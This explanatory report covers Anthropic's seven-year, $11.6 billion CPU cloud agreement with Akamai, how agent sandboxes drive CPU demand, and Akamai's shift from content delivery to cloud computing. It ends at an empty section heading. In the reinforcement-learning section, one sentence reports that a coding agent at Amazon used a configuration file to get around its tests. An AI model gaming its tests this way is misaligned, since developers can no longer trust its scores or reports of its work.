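# Anthropic's $11.6 billion CPU computing contract with Akamai

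## The two companies and the agreement in outline

On 24 September 2026 Akamai Technologies, a US internet infrastructure company, announced that the AI developer Anthropic had committed to buy about $11.6 billion of cloud computing from it over seven years. The agreement covers work done on central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips that run ordinary software. The two companies may expand it by up to $9 billion, to a total of about $20 billion. Akamai also issued Anthropic a warrant, a right to buy shares at a fixed price, which could give Anthropic about 5% of Akamai's common stock. Akamai's shares rose 22% in extended trading that day, according to KSL's *Akamai signs $11.6 billion cloud deal with Anthropic*, a Reuters story.

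### The customer and the supplier

Anthropic develops the Claude models, which answer questions, write software and carry out longer tasks for users. In September 2026 it was still private but preparing to list its shares on a stock exchange. It had been signing very large computing contracts all year. A month before the Akamai announcement, as KSL notes, Reuters reported that Anthropic had agreed to spend $45 billion renting capacity at a West Virginia campus of the cloud company Nscale. The Akamai commitment is about a quarter of that.

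Akamai, headquartered in Cambridge, Massachusetts, became known for its content delivery network (CDN), servers in many places that store copies of web content close to users. It now earns more from protecting customers' websites and systems against attacks. Akamai (2026) reported 2025 revenue of $4.208 billion, of which security brought in $2.243 billion. The Anthropic agreement belongs to Cloud Infrastructure Services (CIS), the reporting line for rented computing, storage and networking, which brought in $314 million, or about 7.5% of the total.

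The $11.6 billion is nearly three times Akamai's total 2025 revenue and about 37 times that of CIS. These comparisons overstate the deal's relative size because they set seven years of revenue against one. Akamai expects about $1.7 billion a year from the agreement once all the capacity is in service, which is more than five times the 2025 revenue of CIS.

### What Anthropic is renting

A CPU has a modest number of cores, each of which can quickly run a varied series of instructions and choose the next step based on earlier results. For example, it can open a file, check a password and return an error if the password is wrong. An accelerator, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU) or Google's tensor processing unit (TPU), is much less flexible, but it has thousands of simple arithmetic units that perform the same operation on many numbers at once. Language models run on accelerators because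 they produce text by repeatedly multiplying very large tables of numbers.

Much of the computing around the model runs on CPUs rather than accelerators. If a user asks Claude to find the error in a spreadsheet, for example, accelerators run the model as it decides what to look for and writes a short program to look for it. A CPU opens the spreadsheet and runs the program.

Akamai has sold both GPU and CPU capacity to AI customers. In March 2026, it gave details of a four-year, $200 million contract for a US technology company to use a cluster of several thousand Nvidia Blackwell GPUs, along with some other cloud services (Akamai, 2026). The September agreement is worth 58 times as much, and Riley (2026), in *Akamai shares jump more than 20% on $11.6B Anthropic computing deal*, describes it as built around CPU workloads. It also covers related cloud services, so "CPU contract" is a fair but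 slightly loose label.

Anthropic could have bought the machines itself. A company that owns its computing pays for the servers upfront, finds a building with enough power and cooling, hires staff to run everything, and takes the loss if it buys too much or the equipment ages badly. A cloud customer instead pays to use a provider's machines. In the most familiar form of cloud computing, the customer pays by the hour or second and can stop at any time, so the provider bears nearly all the risk that the machines will sit idle.

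A seven-year commitment is somewhere between renting and owning. Anthropic gives up most of the freedom to leave, which is the usual attraction of the cloud, but Akamai has to pay for the equipment upfront. Akamai will not own everything it rents out, because it buys the hardware but contracts for data centre space and power.

### Commitment, revenue and capital expenditure

A commitment is the amount a customer has contracted to buy. It becomes revenue only as the supplier delivers the service. Nordqvist (2026), in *Akamai's 11.6 billion dollar Anthropic deal*, reports that Akamai's securities filing makes the arrangement subject to conditions on delivery and service availability, so Akamai must first provide the working capacity that Anthropic has promised to pay for.

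In May 2026, under an earlier contract, a customer committed $1.8 billion to Akamai over seven years, an average of about $64 million a quarter. The Next Web reported that Akamai expected only $20 million to $25 million from the contract in the fourth quarter of 2026, the first quarter in which it would produce revenue. Lincoln (2026), in *What Akamai Technologies (AKAM) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*, reports that delays in supply chains and at other companies' data centres had pushed about $30 million of revenue from two cloud deals out of the fourth quarter and into 2027. According to Ed McGowan, Akamai's chief financial officer, neither contract lost any of its total value.

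Anthropic has not committed to buying the possible further $9 billion of services. Any such purchase is subject to mutually agreed terms, according to Telecompaper's *Akamai signs USD 11.6 bln cloud contract with Anthropic*, and McGowan told investors that Akamai's outlook for 2028 assumes none of these orders. The $20 billion figure in some accounts of the deal combines the contracted $11.6 billion with this possible $9 billion.

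The run rate is the revenue per year once the contracted capacity is fully in service. Akamai's investor presentation, as summarised by Nordqvist, projected first service in late 2027, a build-up through 2028 and then a run rate of about $1.7 billion. Annual revenue will be lower while capacity is still being added. McGowan made the same point about all the large cloud contracts that Akamai signed in 2026. Together they should reach a run rate of about $2.2 billion by the end of 2028, but Akamai will collect less than that during the year.

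These figures also suggest that the seven years begin with delivery. Seven years at the full rate of $1.7 billion a year come to $11.9 billion, close to the announced sum. If the term ran from September 2026, it would end in September 2033. With service starting in late 2027, Akamai would then receive less than six years of payments, or roughly $10 billion even with no build-up period. A start at delivery also fits Nordqvist's report that the filing gives initial seven-year terms to the individual project plans under the agreement. If the term does start then, payments would continue into 2034 or 2035.

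Capital expenditure (capex) is spending on long-lived assets such as servers and data centre equipment. It comes before revenue because a company needs servers before it can rent them out. Akamai estimates that the $11.6 billion commitment will require about $5.5 billion of capex, or 47 cents for each dollar Anthropic has promised. About $1.7 billion of that falls in 2026, to secure memory and other components early. This one-time spending happens to equal the contract's yearly revenue run rate. The deal leaves Akamai's revenue forecast for 2026 unchanged.

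According to Lincoln, Akamai forecast revenue of $1.145 billion to $1.170 billion and capex of $2.445 billion to $2.645 billion for the last three months of 2026. It therefore expected to spend more than twice its revenue on equipment, mostly for the Anthropic contract. The first service starts about a year later, and until then the deal will appear in Akamai's accounts mainly as cash going out.

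### From May to November 2026

The public history of the deal is short:

- **7 May.** In its first-quarter results Akamai (2026) disclosed the $1.8 billion contract, and described the customer only as a leading US "frontier model provider", meaning a developer of the most capable AI models. On 8 May Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Inks $1.8 Billion Computing Deal With Akamai* (2026) identified the customer as Anthropic, on the word of people familiar with the matter.
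- **18 September.** The warrant agreement between Akamai and Anthropic bears this date.
- **24 September.** Akamai announced the $11.6 billion agreement and the warrant, and this time it named the customer.
- **5 November.** Akamai published its third-quarter results. On the call with investors McGowan said that the company had contracted for all the data centre space and power that the agreement needs, and had secured about 70% of the hardware, memory and other components.

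Accounts differ slightly on the September dates. KSL reports that the companies signed on Thursday 24 September, the day of the announcement, but the warrant agreement is dated Friday 18 September. The gap is probably due to US securities rules, which give a listed company four business days to report a material agreement. The fourth business day after 18 September was 24 September. Some later reports date the announcement to 25 September, when much of the trade press covered it, but dpa-AFX's *Akamai, Anthropic Enter $11.6 Bln Multi-year Cloud Agreement* (2026) confirms the Thursday date.

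### Who disclosed what

Nearly everything outsiders know about the agreement comes from Akamai. As a listed company, it had to report the deal, which it did in a Securities and Exchange Commission filing, a press release and an investor presentation. These gave the size and length of the commitment, the main terms of the warrant, the capex estimate and the expected timing of the revenue. Anthropic has added very little. Riley quotes only Tom Leighton, Akamai's co-founder and chief executive, and the only outside source in KSL's story is an analyst at the research firm Emarketer. According to Reuters, both companies declined to comment in May on the report that Anthropic was the unnamed customer.

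This one-sidedness matters more for some statements than for others. Akamai faces legal consequences if it misstates the size of a contract in a securities filing, so there is little reason to doubt the $11.6 billion figure. The $5.5 billion of capital expenditure, the late 2027 start and the run rate are Akamai's forecasts, which could prove wrong even if made in good faith. Akamai is also the source of the claim that Anthropic's demand for CPUs is "accelerating". The claim is plausible given the size of the contract, but Anthropic has not publicly explained what it wants the processors for or why it chose Akamai.

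Nordqvist, who worked from the filing and the investor presentation, gives no number of processors, list of sites or price per unit, and neither do Riley or KSL. Riley mentions a distributed network with thousands of points of presence, but that describes Akamai's network as a whole and doesn't show where Anthropic's servers will be. Lincoln reports McGowan's remarks in November that Akamai had found the space and the power, but gives no location for either. Without a processor count or a unit price, nobody outside the two companies can work out what Anthropic pays for an hour of CPU time or whether it got a better rate than a smaller customer would, so the comparison can only use total dollars.

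Akamai said that the new agreement came on top of more than $2.8 billion of cloud infrastructure commitments from earlier in 2026. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic teams up with Akamai in $11.6bn cloud partnership*, attributes that sum to the previous deal between the two companies. But KSL and Riley both treat it as the total of several contracts, which must be right because the May contract was worth $1.8 billion.

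The new agreement brings the commitments that Akamai signed in 2026 to about $14.4 billion. Bloomberg's anonymous sources identified the May customer as Anthropic, but this has not been publicly confirmed. If they were right, Anthropic accounts for about $13.4 billion of the total, or 93%.

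## Why AI services need more CPUs

Anthropic has not explained why it needs so many CPUs, but other AI companies and university researchers have published measurements of their own CPU use. Most of these measurements concern agents, which are AI models that work through a task in many steps, using software tools.

### A bug fix, step by step

Suppose an online shop sometimes charges customers twice, and a programmer asks a coding agent to fix it. The request first reaches ordinary web servers, which check the programmer's account, apply usage limits and pass the text on. This work runs on CPUs but takes very little of their time. An accelerator then runs the model, which reads the request and writes a command, perhaps to search the shop's code for the function that takes payments.

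The command is text that a computer still has to run, so the service starts a sandbox, an isolated computing environment for an agent's code or browser. The isolation is necessary because nobody has checked the commands, and a mistaken one could delete files or reach another customer's data. Most sandboxes are containers or microVMs. Containers on the same server share one kernel, the part of the operating system that controls the hardware. A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel, so it is better isolated than a container but uses more memory and starts more slowly.

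To start the sandbox, the server needs an image, a package of files with the operating system, programming tools and libraries that the project depends on. Images for coding tasks are often several gigabytes, so this step loads the network and the disk more than the CPU. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on Amazon's sandbox service, reports a median start time of 17.4 seconds when the server had to download the image and 4.1 seconds when it already had a copy.

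The sandbox runs the search and returns the matching lines as text, and the accelerator runs the model again on those lines to generate the next command. The agent repeats this cycle many times. Searching and reading files use little CPU. The CPU load rises after the model rewrites the payment function, when the sandbox installs missing packages (network and disk), compiles the program (CPU) and runs the shop's tests (CPU and memory). The sandbox may also open a browser to check the payment page, which takes a lot of CPU and memory. If a test fails, the sandbox sends the error message back to the model and the cycle continues.

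*AgentCgroup* (2026) reports timings for coding agents on 144 tasks, using Anthropic's small Haiku model and the Chinese model GLM. Starting the container and the agent took 31–48% of the total time, the model's work took 40–45% and the tools took 13–24%. Reading or editing a file took under half a second. Shell commands, which include compiling and testing, averaged 4 to 6 seconds, but the longest took about a thousand times as long as the shortest. Start-up happens once per task, so its share would shrink in a longer session.

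While the tests run, the model isn't generating anything for this programmer, so a busy service can use the accelerator for other customers' requests. The sandbox waits whenever the model is writing, and the service can then give its CPU time to another sandbox. But the service can't simply delete the waiting sandbox, because it holds the edited files, the installed packages and any programs still running. A sandbox therefore occupies memory throughout the task but needs the CPU only in bursts.

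### Thousands of attempts at once

Developers also run agents in sandboxes to train them through reinforcement learning. The model tries to fix the same bug several times, each time in a separate sandbox. A program tests and scores each attempt, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The software then repeats this process thousands of times with other tasks.

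In Amazon's system, each attempt at a coding task needs two sandboxes. The agent works in one, and when it stops, the training software copies its changes into the other and runs the official tests there. This makes it harder for an agent to cheat, as an earlier one at Amazon did by using a configuration file to get around the tests. Yan and colleagues count 3.1 million sandboxes over two weeks in October 2026, for 122 training runs that used up to 432 GPUs at once. Demand came in bursts. In one group of runs, requests for new sandboxes averaged 1.8 per second but reached 132 in one second.

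*DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang et al., 2026) describes a larger system at the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek. One unit of it has nearly 160 servers with 30,000 CPU cores. It runs about 3 million sandboxes a day, with up to 380,000 open at once, and a single job can request 32,000. The median container lasts 17.4 minutes, but one in a hundred lasts more than three hours.

Different stages of an attempt are limited by different hardware. According to *ProRL Agent* (2026), start-up is limited by the disk and the network, and the agent's run by the GPUs. Grading a maths answer can be almost instant, while running a full set of software tests can take several minutes.

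Slow grading can hold up accelerators. At Amazon, the GPUs that update the model spent 65–78% of each training step waiting for graded attempts. In several sets of runs, Yan and colleagues traced part of this wait to running the tests, which took 8–11% of step time when the grader used one set of tests and 38% when it used two. Waiting for a fresh grading sandbox added 4.5–6.8%.

CPUs are cheap compared with accelerators, so a company has good reason to keep plenty of them to avoid such delays. Yan and colleagues estimate that, at list prices, sandboxes cost 1.7–4.0% as much as the GPUs. Still, in the production system that *VenusRL* (2026) describes, sandboxes made up more than 60% of non-GPU costs over three months.

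### Search, data preparation and request handling

An agent that answers questions from a company's documents first has to find the relevant passages. A CPU often does this by comparing the question with an index of the stored text, then passes the best matches to the model. Web search also involves fetching pages over the network and extracting the readable text. One search program can serve many users, but *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) explains that coding agents commonly use a separate container for each request, so that one user's files and programs do not interfere with another's. Coding is therefore likely to need far more containers per user.

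Before they train a model, developers also remove duplicates, spam and broken pages from huge collections of text. This is mostly file handling and text comparison, which suits CPUs, and developers can run it when demand is lower if capacity is short. Users' requests need to be handled right away, but each one takes little CPU work.

### How time and energy divide

*Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* (Raj, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) measured five kinds of agent on two machines. One machine had a 64-core Intel CPU and an Nvidia RTX Pro 6000 GPU. The other had a 72-core Nvidia Grace CPU and a faster GPU, the Nvidia H200. The models were small, with at most 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and ran on the machine's own GPU. The researchers ran each workload five times and recorded how much of the total time the model and its tools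 each took.

| Agent's task | Main tool | Tools' share of time, RTX Pro 6000 machine | Tools' share of time, H200 machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about documents | Exact search through 115 GB of text | 81–83% | up to 89% |
| Chemistry, heavy molecules | Generating molecular structures | 85% | 88% |
| Web search | Summarising pages on the CPU | 48–55% | 40–45% |
| Coding | Running commands and Python programs | 25–38% | up to 65% |
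| Mathematics | Calling an online calculator | about 12% | about 23% |

In coding, the tools' share of the time rose on the H200 machine because the model finished its part sooner, while the programs still had to run on a CPU. If accelerators keep improving faster than CPUs, that share will keep growing.

The CPU also reached capacity before the GPU. When the number of coding tasks running at once rose from 64 to 128, the average tool call took 1.53 times as long on the Intel CPU and 1.94 times as long on the Grace. The model took only 1.06 times as long on average on the H200 GPU. A GPU can process many requests to the same model together, whereas 128 separate test programs have to share 64 or 72 CPU cores.

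Raj and colleagues also measured how much energy each chip in the H200 machine used above its idle level. The CPU accounted for 61% of this energy in document search, but in coding it accounted for only 10–16% with up to eight tasks at once and 33% with 128. The coding share is probably lower because a test program may keep one core busy for a long time while the other 71 do nothing, which uses little power. A service whose agents spend half their time on tools therefore doesn't need to spend half its hardware budget on CPUs.

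*AgentLens* (2026) measures how heavily a tool call uses the processor by dividing the call's CPU time by the time elapsed. A result of 1 means the call keeps one core fully busy on average. The coding agent SWE-agent scored 1.33, and MetaGPT, in which several agents share a software project, scored 1.34. CPU work was infrequent over a whole task but intense when it occurred.

Companies that run sandboxes in production see much lower CPU use. In Amazon's training runs, sandboxes spent 74–91% of their lifetimes waiting for the model. In a separate sample, Amazon sandboxes used an average of 10.5% of their reserved CPU. At DeepSeek, about 90% of sandboxes used no more than 5% of their requested CPU on average. Because these figures compare CPU use with reserved capacity, they are compatible with the larger shares that Raj and colleagues found. A sandbox that reserves four cores and runs a one-core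 program for a fifth of its lifetime uses 5% of its reservation.

Laboratory tests could overstate or understate how much CPU capacity a commercial service needs. A large commercial model will probably take longer to produce each command than a small model with a GPU to itself, which lowers the tools' share of the time. Raj and colleagues also chose an exact search and a summariser that runs on the CPU, while a commercial service might use a quicker approximate search and let the model write the summary. On the other hand, paying customers may have much larger test suites, or agents that keep several browsers open for hours. The tests also leave out daily peaks and users who keep a session open while they are away.

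Two of the study's five authors work for Intel, which sells CPUs. But the study describes its hardware and methods in detail, and it reports that the mathematics agent hardly needed the CPU, which is evidence against its being just a sales pitch. The Amazon and DeepSeek figures come from daily operation, but they concern training and evaluation. None of these measurements covers a service with paying users, such as Claude.

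### From sessions to cores

A rough estimate of the CPUs a service needs multiplies three numbers: the sessions open at once, the virtual CPUs per sandbox and the share of time that these are active. A virtual CPU (vCPU) is the unit in which clouds rent out processors, usually half of a physical core. Take one million sessions with 2 vCPUs each, the usual size in Amazon's training runs, and assume that they are active 10% of the time. The service then needs 1,000,000 × 2 × 0.10 = 200,000 vCPUs. Changing one factor at a time gives:

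| Sessions open at once | vCPUs per sandbox | Share of time active | vCPUs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 10% | 200,000 |
| 5,000,000 | 2 | 10% | 1,000,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 8 | 10% | 800,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 5% | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 25% | 500,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 100% | 2,000,000 |

The estimate in the 8-vCPU row is probably too high. The coding agents in *AgentLens* kept only about 1.3 cores busy during a tool call, so most of a larger sandbox would be idle in that kind of work. The last row is for a service that reserves full capacity for every open sandbox, as Amazon does for training. Such a service needs ten times as many vCPUs as one that shares them perfectly.

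Sandboxes cannot share CPUs perfectly, because they start in bursts and many need the CPU at the same moment. DeepSeek begins sending some new sandboxes to rented cloud machines when its own servers pass 80% utilisation. A service that aimed to keep the same 20% of capacity spare would need 250,000 vCPUs instead of 200,000.

Memory can limit the number of sandboxes per server more than CPUs do. At 8 GiB per sandbox, one type of 96-vCPU server in Amazon's cluster has enough vCPUs for 46 sandboxes but enough memory for only 21. A million sessions with fully reserved memory would need about 48,000 of these servers, whereas about 2,100 would be enough to supply 200,000 vCPUs. DeepSeek reserves much less memory per sandbox. At its peak, it has nearly 13 open sandboxes per core, with an average of about 0.7 GB of memory available to each. At that density, a million sandboxes would need about 79,000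 cores, or 420 of DeepSeek's much larger servers.

A similar calculation gives a sense of the contract's scale. At a purely hypothetical price of 2 cents an hour per vCPU, memory included, the $1.7 billion a year that Akamai expects would rent about 9.7 million vCPUs around the clock, enough to reserve 2 each for nearly 5 million sandboxes.

### The server-CPU market in 2026

Sales of server CPUs rose sharply in 2026. Revenue at Intel's data centre group was 59% higher in the second quarter than a year earlier, a record, according to Martin (2026), in *Intel’s CPU Market Share Falls To 31-Year Low*. Intel was losing market share to its rival AMD at the time. Mercury Research, a firm that tracks CPU sales, put Intel's share of the combined PC and server market below 70% for the first time since 1995. Lilly (2026) reports in *AMD Snatches More Server CPU Share As Intel Rallies In Desktop Market*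 that AMD's share of server processors had risen to 35.5% by November. Intel's growth therefore came from a growing market, not from winning customers from AMD.

Mercury's second-quarter report compared only Intel and AMD. It left out CPUs based on Arm designs, including Nvidia's Grace and the processors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft have developed for their own clouds, so its figures may miss a good part of the growth.

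The supply of server CPUs did not keep up with demand. In July, *Server CPUs are AI boom's next scarce commodity* (Hsiao, 2026) described a shortage that had spread from accelerators to memory and networking equipment, and then to server CPUs, which used to be plentiful. Intel and AMD were reportedly pushing Chinese cloud and internet companies into long-term purchase commitments. On 29 October, Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, told investors he was "disappointed" that the company had been unable to meet strong demand in the third quarter, according to *Intel’s CEO Is ‘Disappointed’ It Couldn’t Meet ‘Strong’ CPU Demand* (Martin, 2026). Intel's data centre revenue growth still set a 15-year record, and Tan expected more trouble meeting server demand in the coming quarters.

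A buyer that expects a shortage has reason to book capacity years ahead, which is consistent with Anthropic's contract. Renting also makes Akamai responsible for finding the processors.

Martin names agents as one big driver of the demand, because they lead companies to install more CPUs in their data centres. Intel has an interest in this explanation, as its business depends on CPUs and it has sold few accelerators. So does Akamai, which rents out CPUs. The sales figures can't show how much of the growth comes from agents, because companies also buy CPUs for servers full of accelerators and to replace old machines. Higher prices raise revenue even if the number of processors stays the same, and customers who fear a shortage may order more than they need.

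The Amazon and DeepSeek papers are better evidence that agents need CPUs, since both companies would save money by running their sandboxes on fewer CPUs. The papers also show how much the ratio of CPUs to accelerators can vary. One Amazon test with 16 GPUs ran 64 attempts at a time and reserved 2 vCPUs for each, or 8 vCPUs per GPU. Other experiments with 16 GPUs ran 128 attempts at a time, which required 16 vCPUs per GPU. Neither figure includes the sandboxes used for grading.

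### Packing sandboxes more tightly

If sandboxes use only 5% or 10% of the CPU they reserve, the same hardware could run far more agents. Operators usually do this by overcommitting, which means promising the sandboxes more total CPU time than the server has and relying on few of them needing it at once. DeepSeek has run at least 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs on one server without trouble, and it lets urgent tasks go ahead of the rest.

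Memory is harder to share than CPUs. When CPUs run short, everything slows down a little, but when memory runs out, the server can't create another sandbox. In the system that *VenusRL* describes, memory capacity is the main limit on the number of sandboxes per server, although average use is only around 8%. DeepSeek partly solved the problem with software that finds file data a microVM has stopped using and returns the memory to the server. In a test, this cut memory consumption by 21.2%.

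Better scheduling also helps. Raj and colleagues sent web search tasks to the H200 machine and varied how many could run at once. At 13 new requests per second, the machine completed 1.7 times as many tasks with a limit of 64 as with a limit of 256, because its cores lost less time switching between tasks.

*SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) presents lighter sandboxes that don't use containers and were consistently more efficient than a container-based system. But even these slowed down when 256 of them ran on one server, because they competed for the CPU and the disk. Spreading the 256 over two servers brought the preparation time back to about what one server needed for 128.

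Tight packing can also distort the results. *TideSand* (2026) studies research agents, which use the results of each experiment to choose the next. If such an agent rewrites a program to make it faster, then tests it while other sandboxes are using much of the CPU, the new version may look slower than the old one, and the agent may discard a good idea. When the paper compared strict reservation with simple overcommitment on the same tasks, some of the agents' final scores were higher under overcommitment and others were lower.

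The conditions in which code runs can also affect its grade. Yan and colleagues tested 500 reference solutions to coding tasks and found that 15 received different verdicts under different conditions. Most of these cases were related to blocked internet access rather than the CPU, but Amazon still does not overcommit its sandboxes at all. DeepSeek accepts some interference. Sharing a physical core with other work increased the response time of its urgent tasks by 45.2%, and a scheduling change reduced that increase to 17.3%.

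Some of the CPU time that companies reserve brings them little benefit. Amazon tried starting grading sandboxes in advance, which cut the median wait for one from 6.2 seconds to 0.12. But this reserved 2.46 times as much CPU time for sandboxes, mostly because they sat idle until needed, and Yan and colleagues found no clear evidence that training went faster. Amazon now starts sandboxes on demand by default.

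The 2026 CPU shortage may well pass as manufacturers add capacity and nervous customers stop ordering ahead, but agents are much less likely to stop needing CPUs. Better packing could reduce the number of cores per agent several-fold, as the gap between Amazon and DeepSeek suggests, but cheaper sandboxes would also encourage companies to run more agents. Faster accelerators also increase the need for CPUs. When a model writes its commands in half the time, the sandbox waits half as long between them, so it is active for a larger share of its life and fewer sandboxes can share a core. The net effect over seven years is very hard to predict, and Anthropic accepted the risk of misjudging it when it committed to a fixed sum.

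### What Anthropic may run at Akamai

Anthropic may want the processors to run sandboxes for AI agents. This is an inference, because Akamai mentioned only "CPU workload demands" in the words Kelly quotes. It is a reasonable inference, since Anthropic sells a coding agent, Claude Code, and other developers need huge numbers of sandboxes to train theirs. Akamai's website lists a product called Agent Sandbox, but nothing there connects it to Anthropic.

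Sandboxes also suit this arrangement because they can run far from the accelerators. A command and its output are usually short pieces of text, which can cross a continent in under a tenth of a second, while the model may take several seconds to write the next command. DeepSeek already runs sandboxes remotely at busy times, when 200 rented cloud machines absorb about 30% of the overflow from one unit of its system. Huang and colleagues first had to copy 30 TB of images to cloud storage, enough for 70% of the container tasks. Anthropic could likewise run its models elsewhere and its sandboxes at Akamai, as long as it kept the images close to the sandboxes.

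Training may not account for the whole contract. If Anthropic's sandboxes cost 1.7–4.0% as much as its accelerators, as Amazon's did, then spending $1.7 billion a year on sandboxes for training would mean spending roughly $42 billion to $100 billion a year on accelerators for training agents. Anthropic may be planning on that scale. If not, it must plan to use much of the capacity for other things, such as sandboxes for paying customers, search, data preparation or the ordinary servers behind its products.

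## How Akamai moved from content delivery to renting out computers

Akamai started in 1998 but only began renting out general-purpose computers in 2022. Its founders, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wanted to stop websites from slowing down when too many people visited at once. Their solution, the content delivery network, supported the company for most of its history. Delivery revenue has been falling for several years, and Akamai has turned first to security and then to cloud computing for growth.

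### How a delivery network makes money

Suppose a newspaper in Ohio has a reader in Madrid. Without a CDN, every photo on the page has to cross the Atlantic, and the newspaper's own servers have to answer every request. With a CDN, the reader's browser connects to a server in or near Madrid. If that server already has the photo, it sends the photo immediately. Otherwise, it fetches the photo from Ohio, passes it on and keeps a copy for the next reader. The page loads faster, and the newspaper needs far fewer servers.

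The newspaper pays mainly for traffic, either by the gigabyte or according to its busiest periods, and often promises a minimum amount. Most of the CDN's costs are for servers and network connections that it needs anyway, so an extra gigabyte costs it very little outside peak hours, and it is tempted to cut prices to win customers. Customers can easily use one CDN's offer to bargain with another, because a photo is the same whichever company delivers it and many large websites use two or more CDNs at once.

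Prices therefore tend to drop when a large customer renews its contract, so delivery revenue grows only if traffic rises enough to more than offset the lower prices. If the price per gigabyte falls by 20% and traffic grows by 25%, revenue stays the same (0.80 × 1.25 = 1.00). If traffic grows by only 10%, revenue falls by 12%.

For a long time, the growth of online video made up for falling prices, but traffic grew more slowly after the pandemic surge. CDNs also lost traffic as some customers began delivering their own video. A company that sends enough video can save money by putting its own servers inside internet providers' networks, as Netflix did with Open Connect, announced in 2012. Only very large customers can do this, but they also have the most traffic.

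Akamai's *Form 8-K* (2025) reports third-quarter delivery revenue of $306 million, down 4% from a year earlier, after a 16% fall the year before. These rates imply about $380 million in the third quarter of 2023, so delivery revenue fell by nearly a fifth in two years. The decline would probably have been larger if Akamai had not taken over customers from Edgio, a bankrupt rival, at the end of 2024.

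### From security to Linode

Security was a natural next step for a CDN because its servers already stand between a website and the public, so they can inspect each request and block an attack before it reaches the site. Akamai expanded this business by buying companies, including Neosec in 2023 and Noname Security in 2024, which both protect the interfaces through which programs exchange data. Security was already bringing in more revenue than delivery by the third quarter of 2023.

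Akamai had to make a larger change to offer cloud computing. It owned many servers, but they ran Akamai's software, and customers could do little more than add small programs to it. A cloud customer expects to rent a virtual machine, a share of a server that behaves like a separate computer, and to install almost anything on it. The provider needs software to create these machines on demand, keep each customer's machines separate, store customers' data and bill them.

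Akamai paid $900 million in 2022 for Linode, a company that already rented virtual machines, mainly to software developers and small businesses, according to The Next Web's *Akamai’s stock had its best day in 22 years*. Linode is still the core of the cloud business. In the 2025 filing, Akamai defined CIS as computing and storage "based on Linode", software from partners, and EdgeWorkers, its product for small programs.

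Akamai then opened more cloud regions, the locations where customers can choose to run their machines. Its *Annual Report 2025* describes a strategy of adding data centres in large cities with few cloud options. By March 2026 Akamai had 41 data centres for this business, and it said "many data center partners" had made the rapid expansion possible.

The new business grew quickly from a small base in 2025, then slowed. CIS revenue was $71 million in the second quarter of 2025, $81 million in the third and, judging by the total for the year, about $94 million in the fourth. It rose by only about $5 million over the next six months, to $99 million in the second quarter of 2026, which was still 39% more than a year earlier. By the end of that quarter Akamai had announced the $200 million and $1.8 billion contracts, but most of their revenue was still to come.

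### The AI products

In October 2025 Akamai launched Inference Cloud, a service for running AI models on Nvidia GPUs. Inference means using a trained model to answer requests. Akamai's *Form 8-K* (2025) on the launch argues that inference should happen close to users, especially for agents. An agent calls a model many times in a row, so the delays add up if every call has to travel to a distant data centre.

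The argument is stronger for some uses than for others. If a coding agent calls a model 50 times and the model takes 4 seconds to answer each call, the task takes more than three minutes. A nearby data centre that saves 80 milliseconds per call would save 4 seconds in total, which the user would hardly notice. The same 80 milliseconds matters a lot to a system that checks card payments for fraud, because it may have to respond in a fraction of a second.

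Tom Leighton, Akamai's chief executive, said the service would meet demand by "putting AI's decision-making in thousands of locations around the world". The launch targeted 20 locations, when the delivery network had more than 4,200.

In November 2025, Akamai bought Fermyon, whose software runs small functions in WebAssembly, a compact program format that starts quickly and needs little memory. In early 2026, Akamai announced that it had acquired thousands more Nvidia GPUs. It advertises savings of up to 86% on inference compared with the largest clouds, but this is its own comparison, and "up to" means that many customers would save less.

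### Five contracts in twenty months

The large orders began before the AI products. Akamai announced five between February 2025 and September 2026.

| Announced | Customer | Value | Length | Average per year | Main chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | A very large technology company | Over $100 million | Several years | Unknown | Not specified |
| February 2026 | A major US technology company | $200 million | 4 years | $50 million | GPUs |
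| May 2026 | A US AI developer, reportedly Anthropic | $1.8 billion | 7 years | $257 million | Not specified |
| August 2026 | A US technology company working on robotics | Over $600 million | 4 years | Over $150 million | Not specified |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | $11.6 billion | 7 years | $1.66 billion | CPUs |

The first contract was closest to Akamai's traditional strengths. Akamai (2025) said it would run the customer's software with Kubernetes, a system for managing containers across many servers, and would distribute user traffic and provide security. The customer could keep traffic and data local. The work sounds like ordinary CPU computing, though the announcement did not specify the chips.

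For the $200 million contract, by contrast, Akamai put the main part of the order, a GPU cluster, in one data centre with enough power for densely packed equipment.

The $1.8 billion contract of May 2026 was nine times as large. Sources who identified Anthropic as the customer told Bloomberg Law that it needed the capacity to meet surging demand for its software. Akamai's shares rose 27% in a day. The contract would add an average of $257 million a year to the cloud segment, CIS, an increase of about two thirds over its annual revenue of about $380 million at the first-quarter rate. The Next Web overstated the increase when it wrote that the contract would more than double the segment's annual revenue.

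Akamai planned to spend $800 million to $825 million within twelve months to fulfill the contract, according to Barchart's *Akamai Technologies Q1 Earnings Call Highlights*. It planned to spend about $700 million of this in the second half of 2026 and the rest in the first half of 2027. Ed McGowan, the chief financial officer, expected Akamai to receive the goods for all seven years of service within the same twelve months. The contract had provisions for changes in component prices.

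Neither Bloomberg Law nor The Next Web gives the type of chip. The planned spending comes to 44–46 cents per dollar of commitment, close to the 47 cents that Akamai estimates for the September agreement, and both contracts last seven years. That would fit a first, smaller order for the same kind of CPU servers, but the evidence is weak because Akamai could reach a similar ratio with GPUs by pricing them differently.

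In August, Akamai signed a four-year contract with a new customer that wanted computing for robotics development. Developing robots often involves training models and running simulations, which would suggest GPUs, but Akamai (2026) did not say which chips it would supply. By then, Akamai had signed more than $2.8 billion of cloud contracts that year. The $200 million, $1.8 billion and $600 million contracts account for about $2.6 billion of that, so the smaller ones totaled roughly $200 million.

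The September agreement was at the time about four times as large as all of Akamai's earlier 2026 cloud contracts combined. Akamai had little time before signing it to show that it could deliver on the earlier ones. Lincoln reports that Leighton said in November that two of the first three large cloud deals were producing revenue and the third should start before the end of the year.

### Where the revenue came from in late 2026

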